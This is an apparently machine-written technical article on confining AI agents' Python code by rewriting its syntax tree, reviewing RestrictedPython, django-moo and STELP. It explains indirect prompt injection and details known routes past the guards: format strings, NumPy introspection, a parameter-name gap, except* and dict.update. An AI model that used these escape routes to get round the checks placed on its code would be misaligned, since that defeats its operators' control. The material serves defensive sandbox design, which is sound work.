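# Sandboxing AI-generated Python code by rewriting its syntax tree before execution

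## How Python code can be rewritten before it runs

Syntax-tree rewriting restrains a Python program by changing it before it runs. The application that receives the program (the host program) parses the source text into an abstract syntax tree (AST), whose nodes stand for calls, attributes, loops and other constructs. It then replaces risky operations in the tree with calls to guard functions (also called hooks) and runs the result. Each guard function performs or refuses an operation after checking it against a policy that specifies which operations, names, modules, files and network hosts the code may use. RestrictedPython, the oldest system of this kind still in use, predates language models. The technique is now also used to restrain AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses the actions) that act by writing Python.

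### Agents that act by writing code

Most agents act through structured tool calls. The model outputs a small JSON object with a function's name and arguments, the host program runs the function, and the model takes another turn with the result. A script can do many such steps in one turn, using loops and variables. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, on 309 tasks from a standard function-calling benchmark. Eleven models did at least as well with code. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop JSON calls once a task needed about 70 at once, but in code it made all 100 out of 100. Three OpenAI models scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower with code because they wrote newline escape sequences instead of real line breaks, which caused syntax errors. The benchmark's functions only recorded their arguments,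 so the result shows whether models can write the right calls in Python but gives little evidence of how their scripts handle live services.

Another reason is that code running inside an application can directly reach its data in memory, open files and interface elements. Xu (2025), in *Every Software as an Agent*, therefore proposes running generated code inside the application that the user wants to operate. In Xu's example, two lines of code replace five steps through a graphical interface. A small prototype, which ran JavaScript in two desktop applications, completed eight of ten tasks with the best of five models. Xu rates this design lowest for safety among the three kinds of agent he compares, because code with this much access can do irreversible damage.

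The code can do damage because it is mistaken or because it is hostile. A mistaken script might delete the wrong folder because the model misread the task or got a path wrong. Code is usually hostile because someone other than the user has got instructions to the model. In prompt injection, an outsider puts text in an agent's input to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes the indirect form, in which an attacker hides the text in a web page, a PDF, an email or the response of an online service. The agent fetches the text with one of its own tools, and the model may treat it as a new instruction. If the agent acts by writing code, its next script can be the attacker's program, running with the user's permissions.

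A guard against mistakes only has to cover what a well-meant program is likely to do, but hostile code can do anything Python makes possible, so a guard against it has to cover far more. The distinction is older than Python. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) found that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment and that their controls existed only "to contain accidents or errors".

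### From source text to running program

Python parses every script into a syntax tree, compiles the tree to bytecode (the instructions that the interpreter executes) and then runs it. The standard library offers each step as a separate function, so a host program can change the tree before compiling it. These functions were not designed for security. Real Python's *python ast* lists linters, type checkers and refactoring tools as common uses for them.

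`ast.parse` takes source text and returns the tree without running the submitted program. A sufficiently large or complex string can still crash the interpreter, according to the Python documentation's *ast* page. Parsing happens before any guard function exists, so a host program that expects hostile input needs to limit the input's size or parse it in a separate process.

`ast.NodeTransformer` is a class that walks the tree and changes it. The programmer writes a subclass with a method for each type of node to be handled, such as `visit_Call` for calls. The node that the method returns replaces the old one, and returning `None` removes the old node. If a node has its own method, the transformer visits the nodes below it only if that method calls `generic_visit`. Otherwise, a rule for calls would rewrite the outer call in `f(g(x))` but not the inner one.

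`compile` accepts either text or a tree and produces a code object, which holds the bytecode. It expects a line number on every node that can have one, and `ast.fix_missing_locations` fills these in for new nodes. Compiling the inspected tree directly is more secure than parsing the text again, because the code that runs is then certain to be the code that passed inspection. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a tool that does this with functions that a language model writes to find patterns in DNA and RNA sequences. `ast.unparse` turns a tree back into source text so that people can read the rewritten program.

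`exec` runs the code object and takes a dictionary of global names as its second argument. The host program puts its guard functions in this dictionary. According to the Python documentation's *Built-in Functions* page, if the dictionary has no `__builtins__` entry, Python inserts the complete standard set of built-in functions, including `open` and `eval`. To provide fewer, the host program has to supply its own entry. Even a short list gives weak protection without other checks, because code can use introspection to get from one object to its class, its module and other loaded objects.

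### A script that deletes a file

Suppose that an agent submits this script, which reads a file and then deletes it:

```python
import os

with open("notes.txt") as f:
    text = f.read()
os.remove("notes.txt")
```

In outline, `ast.parse` returns the following tree:

```
Module
    Import
        alias: os
    With
        item: Call    function: Name open
                      argument: Constant "notes.txt"
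              bound to Name f
        Assign        target: Name text
            Call      function: Attribute read of Name f
    Expr
        Call          function: Attribute remove of Name os
                      argument: Constant "notes.txt"
```

There are three `Call` nodes. The rewriting rule replaces each of them with a call to one guard function, `_call`, and passes the original function along as the first argument:

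```python
class RouteCalls(ast.NodeTransformer):
    def visit_Call(self, node):
        self.generic_visit(node)
        return ast.Call(
            func=ast.Name(id="_call", ctx=ast.Load()),
            args=[node.func, *node.args],
            keywords=node.keywords,
        )
```

Back in source form, the rewritten script looks like this:

```python
import os

with _call(open, "notes.txt") as f:
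    text = _call(f.read)
_call(os.remove, "notes.txt")
```

The host program defines the guard function and runs the steps in order. `may_delete` stands for the policy, and returns true or false for a given path:

```python
def _call(func, /, *args, **kwargs):
    if func is os.remove and not may_delete(*args, **kwargs):
        raise PermissionError("policy forbids deleting this file")
    return func(*args, **kwargs)

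tree = RouteCalls().visit(ast.parse(source))
ast.fix_missing_locations(tree)
exec(compile(tree, "<agent>", "exec"), {"_call": _call})
```

The first two calls pass through, so the script opens and reads the file. At the last line, `_call` receives the function `os.remove` and the string `"notes.txt"`. If `may_delete` returns true, `_call` runs `os.remove` and the script ends as the original would have. If it returns false, `_call` raises an exception and the file is not deleted. The host program can pass the error message to the model, which may then write a script that doesn't delete the file. The exception doesn't undo what the script has already done, so `text` still holds the file's contents.

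This toy version has gaps that a real system must close. The `import` and `with` statements also make Python run functions, but without a `Call` node, so the rule leaves them unchecked. The script could reassign `_call`, so the rewriter has to reject programs that use its reserved names. Rewriting also breaks some harmless code. For example, `locals()` returns its caller's local variables, and after rewriting its caller is `_call`.

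### Matching names and routing every call

A cheaper check would search the tree for a call whose function is the attribute `remove` of the name `os`, and reject the program if it found one. On the script above this works. It stops working as soon as the programmer gives the function another name, which is ordinary Python:

```python
from os import remove as tidy
tidy("notes.txt")
```

The call in this tree has the function `Name tidy`, and no checker would have `tidy` on its list. A more careful checker could follow the import, since the grammar on the Python documentation's *ast* page has a field, `asname`, for the new name. But programs also keep functions in variables and lists and pass them to other functions. The built-in `getattr` fetches an attribute by a string, which the program can compute while it runs. So a checker generally can't determine from the text alone which function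 a name will refer to when the program runs.

Routing avoids the problem by checking each call when it runs. The rewriter turns the last line into `_call(tidy, "notes.txt")` without having to determine what `tidy` refers to. When the line runs, Python looks up `tidy` and passes the function object to `_call`, the guard function. That object is `os.remove`, whatever name the script gave it. `_call` also receives the actual argument, so it can allow deletions in one folder and refuse them in another, even if the script assembled the path from pieces.

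Even when calls are routed through `_call`, someone must decide which ones to allow. The version above uses a deny-list with one entry, so it would let through Python's other functions for deleting files. An allow-list permits only the functions on it, so it also blocks those that nobody thought of, but someone has to list everything that legitimate scripts need.

Name matching is still common. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a system that searches for better programs to put around a language model. The system checks each candidate's syntax tree against a list of banned symbols, then runs the candidate in a sandbox with time limits. For mathematical tasks it allows `eval` and `compile`, although `eval` can run text that the check has never parsed. *STELP* (2026) uses a permitted grammar and also blocks calls to the names `exec` and `eval`. *SpatialClaw* (2026), on an agent for spatial reasoning,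 adds a text search for file-writing methods such as `.save` and `.to_csv`, which the tree check may miss, but this search also relies on a list of names.

Such checks can also flag harmless code. One of the 29 checks in *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) raised security warnings over names from nested helper functions because it did not recognise them. Name matching is probably still useful for catching code that does harm by mistake. A model that deletes a file by accident has no reason to disguise the call, and will most likely write `os.remove`.

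### Four techniques

Rewriting is one of four ways to control Python code from within Python. In the simplest, the host program inspects the syntax tree and either runs the code unchanged or refuses it. *CodeV* (2025), on models that reason about images by writing code, describes a scan that blocks programs that delete, move or rename files. The rules in *SeqMaestro* are stricter. A program may import only a few listed modules, and it may not use Python's special attributes, whose names have two underscores on each side, or mention `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `compile` or `getattr`. This kind of check can refuse a program before any of it runs, which rewriting cannot do. But the check has no access to run-time values, so it must ban `open` altogether, whereas a guard function could permit some files. *SeqMaestro* claims only that these rules, together with a reduced set of built-in functions,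 make accidental or casual misuse difficult. It recommends an isolated process against a determined adversary.

Rewriting delays the decision to allow an operation until the operation is about to run, when its values can be checked. It covers only the submitted source. If a script calls a library function that deletes temporary files, the guard function can check the call but not the deletion inside it, because the library has not been rewritten.

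A tree interpreter, such as the one in Hugging Face's agent library smolagents, executes the syntax tree directly, node by node, instead of compiling it to bytecode. Every operation in the submitted code goes through the interpreter's own functions, so a construct without a corresponding function cannot run. Building a tree interpreter means reimplementing much of Python, and code runs more slowly than it would as bytecode. Library functions still run as ordinary compiled code, so the interpreter, like rewriting, cannot check what happens inside them.

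Run-time patching addresses that blind spot. The host program leaves the submitted source unchanged and replaces a library function in memory, so that callers reach the replacement. In the example, the host would replace `os.remove` with its own function before the script starts, and a Python library that looks up `os.remove` would get the replacement too. Code that saved a reference to the original before the patch can still call it, and C libraries can delete a file through the operating system without using Python's `os` module. Any guard inside the interpreter, whether or not it patches functions, has to be in place before the agent's code starts. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models as programmers of neural-network weights, loads its guard as the interpreter starts up. That guard meters what the code computes, while a separate operating-system sandbox limits what the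 process can reach.

All four techniques work inside the process that they are supposed to control, whereas containers and virtual machines set their limits from outside it.

### Three requirements for a guard

The 1972 Air Force report contains the standard test for mechanisms of this sort. Anderson and his panel described a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. They required any mechanism that implements this idea to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

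The panel used a Honeywell computer of the time to show how hard it is to meet these requirements together. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would have made the mechanism far too large to verify, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

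In the file-deletion example, the `import` and `with` lines similarly bypass `_call`, as does everything inside a library. New versions of Python can also create gaps. Version 3.14 introduced template strings, which have their own node types, and a `NodeTransformer` lets through any node type it has no method for. Rejecting every node type the rewriter does not recognize is therefore safer than checking only for types known to be dangerous. Tampering is also a risk because `_call` and the agent's script share the same process, memory and copy of the `os` module.

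`_call` is only four lines long, but the reliability of its checks also depends on the transformer, Python's parser and compiler, and every function the policy allows. Anderson thought a software interpreter might be enough for a system in which users could only query a database. For general programming, which is what an agent does when it writes Python, he expected the checks to need hardware. He also doubted that break-in tests could replace analysis. He wrote that if a team of testers fails to break in, the system's security remains unknown, and that no team he knew of had yet failed.

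## RestrictedPython: guard functions for attributes, items and writes

RestrictedPython comes from Zope, a web framework that lets users extend a site by writing Python scripts in the browser. The scripts run inside the server and use its objects, but their writers shouldn't get control of the server. An agent's host program faces a similar problem. Safepyrun, a newer tool for running agents' code, has built on RestrictedPython.

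The package is more than 25 years old. *CVS*, a log of changes to Zope's source code, records an update to the package's tree-rewriting module in April 2001 (Shane, 2001). For a long time the package ran only on Python 2. RestrictedPython's *Contributing* says this made it a "critical blocker" for Zope and for Plone, a content management system that runs on Zope. Version 4.0 added support for Python 3 in May 2019. The changelog on PyPI's *RestrictedPython*, the package's page in the public index of Python software, describes that version as a mostly complete rewrite on top of the `ast` module. The old code relied on `compiler`, a standard package that Python 3 no longer includes.

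### The rewriting rules

A host program calls `compile_restricted` where it would otherwise call `compile`. The function parses the source and passes the tree through a subclass of `NodeTransformer`. It then gives the result to Python's own compiler, because the bytecode has to match the interpreter that will run it.

The transformer refuses some constructs and rewrites others. RestrictedPython's *API overview* explains that the package overrides the permissive default of `NodeTransformer`, so a node type without its own method causes an error. New Python syntax therefore stays unavailable until a maintainer writes a method for it. *Usage in frameworks and Zope* describes variants of `compile_restricted` that return a list of errors instead of raising an exception. The host program can show these errors to whoever wrote the code before any of it runs.

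The main rewriting rules are, in outline:

| Operation | Submitted code | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| Read an attribute | `x.foo` | `_getattr_(x, 'foo')` |
| Read an item | `x[0]` | `_getitem_(x, 0)` |
| Write an attribute | `x.foo = 1` | `_write_(x).foo = 1` |
| Write an item | `x[0] = 1` | `_write_(x)[0] = 1` |
| Delete an attribute | `del x.foo` | `del _write_(x).foo` |
| Loop over an object | `for y in x:` | `for y in _getiter_(x):` |
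| Print | `print(x)` | sends the text to an object that `_print_` creates |

Imports and built-in functions need no rewriting, because Python looks them up in a dictionary that the host program can replace. An `import` statement calls a function named `__import__` in that dictionary. The host can leave `__import__` out, which makes every import fail, or supply its own version, which can check the module's name against an allow-list. RestrictedPython comes with three reduced sets of built-ins. The basic one, `safe_builtins`, has no `open`, so a script that calls `open` stops with an error that the name is not defined. The other two add restricted versions of sequence types such as `list` and `range` and access to a few standard modules such as `math` and `random`.

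None of these rules covers an ordinary function call. The toy version in the previous section sent every call to `_call`, whereas RestrictedPython controls how the code gets a function. In the file-deletion script, `import os` would fail unless the host program allowed that module. If the import were allowed, the last line would run as `_getattr_(os, 'remove')("notes.txt")`. The guard function can block access to `os.remove`, but it runs before the call and never receives the path. To allow deletions in one folder only, the guard would have to return a replacement function that checks the path before deleting the file.

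### The documentation's example, line by line

RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* illustrates the rules with a small function, which still uses Python 2's `print` statement:

```python
def f(x):
    x.foo = x.foo + x[0]
    print x
    return printed
```

The function adds the first item of `x` to its attribute `foo`, prints `x` and returns the printed text. `printed` is a special name that RestrictedPython provides for that text. After restricted compilation the function looks roughly like this:

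```python
def f(x):
    _print = _print_()
    _write = _write_
    _getattr = _getattr_
    _getitem = _getitem_

    _write(x).foo = _getattr(x, 'foo') + _getitem(x, 0)
    print >>_print, x
    return _print()
```

The first four lines set up local variables from names that the host program has put in the global dictionary. Three of them each copy a guard function. The other calls `_print_`, a factory that creates a new object to collect text, so each call of `f` starts with an empty collection.

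Python evaluates the right-hand side of the assignment first, calling `_getattr` with the object `x` and the string `'foo'`, and `_getitem` with `x` and the index `0`. Each either returns the value or raises an exception, which would end the function before it changed anything. The plus sign is left unchanged, so no guard function checks the call when addition uses a method of either operand. This doesn't matter for numbers, but it may matter if the host program gives the script objects with their own addition methods.

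RestrictedPython rewrites `x.foo = y` as `_write_(x).foo = y`. The guard function `_write_` receives the object but not the attribute's name or its new value. If it returns `x`, Python sets `foo` on `x` as usual. To protect some attributes and leave others writable, the host program's `_write_` must return a wrapper around `x`. The wrapper's assignment method receives the name and the value and can check both.

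The last two lines send the printed text to the collector and fetch it again, so nothing appears on the server's standard output. This was useful for Zope, where a script's output usually belongs in a web page. An agent's host program can return the text to the model in the same way.

### Names that begin with an underscore

The submitted code must not be able to reassign `_getattr` or any other guard function, so the transformer refuses variable names that begin with an underscore. RestrictedPython's tests cover function definitions, class definitions, `with` statements and comprehensions as well as assignments, because these can also give a name a value. The transformer allows a single underscore, which programmers often use for a value they don't need. Version 4.0 also banned `from module import *`, because it can import underscore names that don't appear in the source.

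Python's introspection attributes, such as `__class__`, begin with underscores, so the transformer rejects them when they appear after a dot. But it doesn't rewrite ordinary calls, so it doesn't check calls to the built-in `getattr`. A host program that offers `getattr` has to supply a checked version under the same name. RestrictedPython includes one, `safer_getattr`, which rejects underscore names at run time.

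The underscore rule doesn't cover some attributes with ordinary names that give access to the interpreter's internals. RestrictedPython allowed access to these attributes until 2023, when the maintainers forbade them by name (CVE-2023-37271). Its *test_inspect.py* checks that the transformer refuses them. These names form a deny-list, so someone has to extend it whenever Python gains another such attribute.

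### What the host program has to supply

According to its documentation, RestrictedPython "only provides the raw material for restricted execution". The transformer rewrites attribute reads as calls to `_getattr_`, but the host program supplies that function. The documentation's print collector example uses Python's unchecked `getattr`. This is enough to demonstrate printing, but a host program that copied the line would have no run-time check on attributes.

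If the host program doesn't supply `_getattr_`, the rewritten code stops safely at its first attribute read because the name doesn't exist. Omitting the dictionary of built-ins is dangerous because the script then gets the full set, including unrestricted imports. RestrictedPython's *Basic usage* warns that code from `compile_restricted` still runs against all available modules unless the host program limits the dictionaries it passes to `exec`. The transformer can also be turned off with `policy=None`, which the maintainers added to help move Zope packages to Python 3.

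A separate package, AccessControl, supplies Zope's guard functions. The maintainers recommend it as an example for other host programs. They also warn that RestrictedPython is "not a sandbox system or a secured environment", and a background page in its documentation advises protecting the application and the server by other means as well.

*Sandboxing and RestrictedPython*, in the Plone 5 documentation, calls RestrictedPython a "bad idea" that "mostly causes headache" and tells developers to avoid writing scripts through the browser if they can. One complaint is that tests are awkward to write, because rewriting the syntax tree requires the source text of all restricted code.

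### Keeping up with Python

Each new version of Python can open a way around the guard functions, so the maintainers have to review every version. They instruct contributors to read the list of changes, compare the new grammar with the old one, and write tests and a transformer method for each new node type. Contributors also have to look for new introspection attributes that belong on the deny-list.

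In 2008, before the rewrite, a student was checking RestrictedPython against Python 2.5 and needed to know every change to the syntax tree, to built-in functions and to the methods of built-in types, in more detail than the official release notes gave. Da Silva asked Python's developers for help on the student's behalf in *Implementing restricted Python in Zope2*.

RestrictedPython's maintainers can take years to decide whether to allow even a trivial construct. The Ellipsis, written as three dots, can stand alone as a statement that does nothing, and programmers use it as a placeholder. Version 4.0 allowed the statement in May 2019, but version 5.0 banned it again four months later because the maintainers weren't fully sure of its security implications. Version 8.2 allowed it again in May 2026. The same week, a preliminary version allowed installation on Python 3.15, with a warning that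 nobody had yet done a security audit. The security review applies only to CPython, the standard implementation, and RestrictedPython doesn't support PyPy or any other.

Python 3.11 introduced `except*`, which handles several exceptions at once, and RestrictedPython allowed it from version 6.0 in November 2022. CPython's handling of `except*` had a type confusion bug, in which the interpreter treats an object as the wrong type. Submitted code could exploit this bug to bypass the guards, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 7.9 out of 10. Reviewing the rewriting rules would not have revealed the bug, because it was in the interpreter. RestrictedPython removed `except*` in version 8.0 in January 2025. The maintainers thought it was probably useless in restricted scripts anyway.

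The flaw that became public in July 2026 was in RestrictedPython's own code. Its check on parameter names left out positional-only parameters, which a caller can't pass by name, so submitted code could replace a guard function inside one of its own functions. GCVE's *Restrictedpython*, a catalogue of vulnerability records, rates the flaw (CVE-2026-55830) at 8.3 out of 10. RestrictedPython 8.3 added the missing check. Python has had positional-only parameters since version 3.8, released in 2019, so the gap may have been open for more than six years.

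Refusing unknown node types didn't prevent this, because positional-only parameters didn't add a node type. Python stores them as the same type of node as other parameters, in a new field of an existing node. The transformer already accepted that node type, and the function that checked the names went through a fixed list of fields. RestrictedPython's comparison of the Python 3.11 and 3.12 grammars shows a similar change, a new field for type parameters on the function node. So a reviewer has to look for new fields as well as new nodes. *CVE-2026-55830 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives GitHub's classification of the flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs.

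Tests didn't reveal the gap either. The project had reached 100% test coverage with version 4.0, and RestrictedPython's tests for version 8.1 tried underscore names in every other kind of parameter. But coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests run, so a missing check doesn't lower it.

The same kind of mistake had occurred more than two decades earlier. Zope's *CVS* has a 2004 entry about a series of security fixes. One was for imports that gave a module a new name and so could rebind names that the security checks depended on. Others concerned newer built-in functions, such as `min` and `enumerate`, and places where Python unpacks a sequence into several variables.

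Changes outside the grammar are probably the hardest to spot. In November 2021, the maintainers reported that their audit of Python 3.10's changes had found nothing that required action. But Python 3.10 had added to `AttributeError`, the exception raised when an attribute doesn't exist, a reference to the object on which the lookup failed. Submitted code could use this reference and the `string` module to obtain protected information (CVE-2024-47532, for which GCVE gives no severity score). Version 7.3 fixed the leak in September 2024. A month earlier, version 7.2 had fixed a possible escape through `safer_getattr`, a protective function supplied by the package.

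### Format strings

The `string` module is part of a longer-running problem with string formatting, which can read attributes without going through the guard functions. In `"{0.name}".format(user)`, the template refers to the `name` attribute of `user`, but the parser treats the whole template as a string constant. The syntax tree therefore has no attribute node for `name`, and the transformer has nothing to rewrite. When the line runs, `format` looks up the attribute with Python's unrestricted `getattr`.

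Until 2023, RestrictedPython let submitted code read protected objects through such templates. The maintainers fixed this flaw, which GCVE rates 8.3 out of 10 (CVE-2023-41039), by blocking the formatting methods in versions 5.4 and 6.2. Host programs with their own attribute guard needed a separate fix. Zope's AccessControl already had a safe version of `format` but still allowed a related method, `format_map`, a flaw that OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2075* (2026) rates 6.8. Zope pointed out in its announcement of the corrected releases that an attacker would need permission to add or edit code on the site. That requirement reduces the risk for a website whose editors are known colleagues, but an agent's host program can't rely on it, since prompt injection may give an outsider control of the code without that permission.

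The problem returned in 2026 for host programs that made the `string` module or its `Formatter` class available. Submitted code could again read attributes without passing the guards, and then run code of its own. GCVE rates the flaw's severity at 8.4 (CVE-2026-76825), and RestrictedPython version 8.4 fixed it. The fix was available by 9 August, when the Linux distribution Debian accepted the new version, and the public record of the flaw followed on 16 September. Debian's *restrictedpython* shows that in early October the stable release still had version 8.0, with both this flaw and the one in the parameter check open as low-priority issues. A host program that relies on Debian's package can therefore stay exposed for months after a fix.

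An f-string such as `f"{user.name}"` is safer because Python parses the expression in the braces as code. The attribute read therefore appears in the syntax tree, and the transformer replaces it with a call to `_getattr_`.

### Agenta and the trouble with allowed libraries

The guards don't check the formatting code because it isn't part of the submitted source, and the same is true of every library that a policy allows. Agenta, an open-source platform for building and evaluating language model applications, had this problem on a larger scale. Its users could write their own evaluation code in Python, which Agenta ran with RestrictedPython inside its API server process.

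Agenta's allow-list included the numerical library NumPy, through which any logged-in user could reach Python's introspection tools and run arbitrary code on the server. NVD's *CVE-2026-27952 Detail* records that version 0.48.1 fixed this by removing NumPy from the list. NVD scored the flaw's severity at 9.9 out of 10, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-27952* (2026). GitHub, which published the record, scored it 8.8, according to MITRE's *Agenta has Python Sandbox Escape, Leading to Remote Code Execution (RCE)* (2026). The two assessments differ only on whether the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. Agenta stopped using RestrictedPython in version 0.60.

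RestrictedPython doesn't rewrite an allowed library, so the library's own imports use the real `__import__` and its attribute reads use the real `getattr`. When a library imports a module, that module usually becomes an attribute of the library under its ordinary name. Submitted code can then read the module from the library, even if the host program would have refused to import it directly. Each read goes through `_getattr_`, but a guard that only checks for underscores allows the name. The flaw didn't depend on malicious code or a bug in NumPy.

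NumPy can also save arrays to files and load them, so a script can still write files if the host program removes `open` from the built-ins but allows all of NumPy. To prevent this, someone has to go through the library and decide which functions to make available. For a large library, that may be more work than writing the rewriter.

RestrictedPython's documentation says that much of a language's power comes from its libraries, and that host programs must check calls to them as well. But choosing safe modules is difficult even for the package's maintainers. One of the three sets of built-ins they supply includes the `string` module, and they suggested removing it from that set as a workaround for the 2024 leak.

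### How django-moo limits what libraries expose

django-moo, a server for text-based multiplayer games, takes a more elaborate approach. Players program the game's objects in Python, and their programs, called verbs, run under RestrictedPython in the same process as the server's Django database code. django-moo's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference* describes guard functions that check both an attribute's name and the value returned by reading it.

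If a verb reads an attribute of a module and the result is another module, the guard raises an exception unless the second module is on the allow-list. This rule would have stopped Agenta's users from moving from NumPy to Python's introspection tools, unless Agenta had also allowed each module on the way. The host program must therefore list every submodule that legitimate code needs. The rule doesn't cover a single function that a library has imported from a forbidden module, because that function is an ordinary attribute of the library and not a module.

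The developers also removed modules and names that they couldn't make safe. They took `string` off the allow-list because of its formatting class, and `format` and `format_map` are unavailable on strings, so verbs have to use f-strings or simple replacement instead. The built-in `type` is missing too, because verbs could use it for introspection. A second list blocks some names inside modules that verbs may import. It applies to attribute reads as well as imports, so a verb can't import the whole module and read a blocked name from it.

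Django's database library was harder to restrict, because verbs need it to look things up. A verb can legitimately receive a query result, which also has methods that change or delete all the matching records at once. These methods send commands straight to the database and skip the permission checks that django-moo applies to individual records. The guard therefore uses an allow-list of methods for query results. If a future version of Django adds another way to delete records, verbs won't be able to use it until a developer adds it to the list.

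An alternative is to wrap every outside object before the submitted code receives it. *Untrusted interpreters*, from untrustedpython, describes an environment where all access to outside objects goes through these wrappers, called proxies, which check each operation. The host program then doesn't need to recognise dangerous types one by one, but it must ensure that no unwrapped object gets in.

django-moo checks permissions inside the `save` and `delete` methods of its database records, in case its guards fail. A verb can still get hold of a record indirectly, through a collection with a harmless name, but the checks apply however the verb reached the record. A host program can add such checks only to classes it controls. It could protect its own customer records this way, for example, but not the functions in `os`.

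Because verbs share the server's memory, the guards' own data needs protection too. django-moo decides whose permissions apply from a list of who called whom. It gives verbs a copy of this list, because a verb with the original could add an administrator to it and later act with that person's permissions. It also makes a fresh copy of RestrictedPython's built-ins for each environment, because all code in a server process shares the original dictionary, and a change to it might briefly give another player's verb the unguarded `getattr`. These copies protect only the list and the built-ins.

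The guards reject dictionary keys that begin with an underscore, but Python's `dict.update` method runs in compiled C code and can insert such keys without calling the guards. The developers consider the risk low and have deliberately left this gap open, recording the behaviour in a test. Closing it would mean replacing Python's dictionary with a custom class, which might break verbs that pass dictionaries to standard library functions.

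## STELP: a permitted grammar, then rewritten code

Researchers at the American bank Capital One presented STELP (Secure Transpiler and Executor of LLM-Generated Programs) in January 2026. RestrictedPython rewrites a few kinds of operation and leaves the policy to the host program, whereas STELP gives every permitted type of node its own controlled function and takes its policy from a configuration that the operator fills in. A transpiler translates source code from one language into another, but STELP translates Python into Python with checks added.

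The developers intended STELP for systems where nobody reads the code before it runs, such as agents that act by writing scripts, or automated maintenance of test suites. They recommend it as one layer of defence and don't rule out containers, but they object to the overhead of starting one for each request.

### One function for each type of node

STELP parses the submitted program and compares every node in the tree with a list of permitted node types. *STELP* includes the configuration that the developers wrote for their safety test, which permits function definitions, loops, conditions, imports, comprehensions and ordinary expressions. Class definitions and `with` statements aren't on the list, so under this configuration STELP would refuse the file-deletion script from the first section. The configuration also bans calls to `exec` and `eval` by name, and `while True` loops.

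Other parts of the configuration apply while the program runs. The program may use about 25 built-in functions and eight standard modules, including `math`, `re` and `string`. It is limited to five levels of nested loops, 100,000 loop iterations and 200 milliseconds of running time.

If the tree passes, STELP turns each node into a call to a function for that type of node. The one for function calls is `execute_Call`. The developers use the statement `x = 1 + 3` as an example. Its rewritten form would look roughly like this, with the other names modelled on `execute_Call`:

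```python
execute_Assign(
    "x",
    execute_BinOp("+", execute_Constant(1), execute_Constant(3)),
)
```

Python evaluates the innermost calls first. The addition function takes the two constants and returns 4, which the assignment function stores under the name `x`. STELP tracks the variables and their values, and can report them if the program fails.

STELP rewrites code, since the program Python runs differs from the one the model submitted, but it also behaves like a tree interpreter. Its own functions carry out the operation at each node, and it produces and runs the new code one statement at a time. RestrictedPython leaves addition to compiled Python, whereas STELP passes even an addition through a controlled function. These functions let STELP count loop iterations, measure nesting and check the clock, but they also make every statement slower.

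In the developers' longer example, a program searches Wikipedia, adds something to a database, then tries to open a network socket. `execute_Call` runs the search and the database function because both are on the list of permitted tools. The last line calls `__import__`, which isn't a permitted built-in, so `execute_Call` stops the program. STELP could have detected the name `__import__` in the tree before running anything, but in this example it stops only when it reaches that line.

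### Controls on tools

A program that runs under STELP can call the agent's tools as ordinary functions. Models sometimes call tools that don't exist, or pass them the wrong arguments. The opening example in *STELP*, a flight-booking program, contains an invented tool and an infinite loop. STELP checks each call against a list of permitted tools and rejects invalid arguments.

It also sets a time limit on each tool call and retries failed calls, waiting longer after each failure. The calls go through a proxy, a separate service that runs them in isolation from the model's program. The developers added the proxy to reduce leaks of sensitive data. Such a proxy can, for example, hold the database password so that the program never has it. The operator can change all of these settings without changing how the model writes its code.

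Automatic retries can cause harm. When a booking call times out, the airline may have made the booking but been slow to confirm it, and a second call could book a second seat. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the action didn't happen, if repeating it changes nothing, or if the receiving service discards duplicates. A Wikipedia search can safely run twice. For bookings and payments, the operator should probably turn retries off unless the service can recognise a repeated request.

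### InjectedHumanEval

The developers tested safety on programs derived from HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short programming problems with working solutions. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, insert 12 kinds of weaknesses into the solutions. These included infinite loops, deadlocks, attempts to read system files, and code that downloads text and runs it. People then read the results and removed those that were incorrect or irrelevant. The resulting benchmark, InjectedHumanEval, contains 470 unsafe samples and the 164 original solutions as safe ones.

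The developers ran CodeShield, Meta's scanner for insecure code, on the same samples:

| | Share of unsafe samples blocked | Share of safe samples allowed |
|---|---|---|
| STELP | 1.00 | 0.981 |
| CodeShield | 0.68 | 0.93 |

STELP therefore blocked every unsafe sample and about three safe ones. CodeShield let through about 150 unsafe samples and blocked 11 or 12 safe ones.

*STELP* also breaks down the 470 blocked samples by the error that stopped them:

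| What stopped the program | Samples |
|---|---|
| A function that wasn't on the list | 311 |
| A `while True` loop | 70 |
| A module that wasn't on the list | 22 |
| The time limit | 19 |
| Limits on the depth of calls or nested loops | 13 |
| A node type outside the permitted grammar | 5 |
| An ordinary run-time error, such as a missing key or a wrong type | 30 |

The permitted grammar, STELP's most distinctive idea, stopped only five programs. The lists of functions and modules stopped 333, or 71%. A much simpler system with the same lists might have done nearly as well on this benchmark.

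Python itself would probably have stopped most of the 30 programs that ended in ordinary errors. STELP's rules and limits stopped the other 440 of the 470, or 94%. Some of the weaknesses are also hardly dangerous in Python. For example, writing past the end of a list can corrupt memory in a C program, but in Python it only raises an exception.

### The comparison with CodeShield

CodeShield was a weak comparison for this test because it was built for a different purpose. Meta's *CodeShield* describes a static-analysis engine that searches generated code in eight programming languages for insecure patterns, to keep them out of production software. The engine doesn't run programs or limit what they do, and it wasn't designed to find infinite loops.

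A chart in *STELP* shows CodeShield detecting only two of the 12 kinds of weakness. Those two kinds make up 80 of the 470 unsafe samples, or 17%, but CodeShield blocked about 320, so it must have blocked many samples of the other kinds too. The chart therefore understates what CodeShield can detect.

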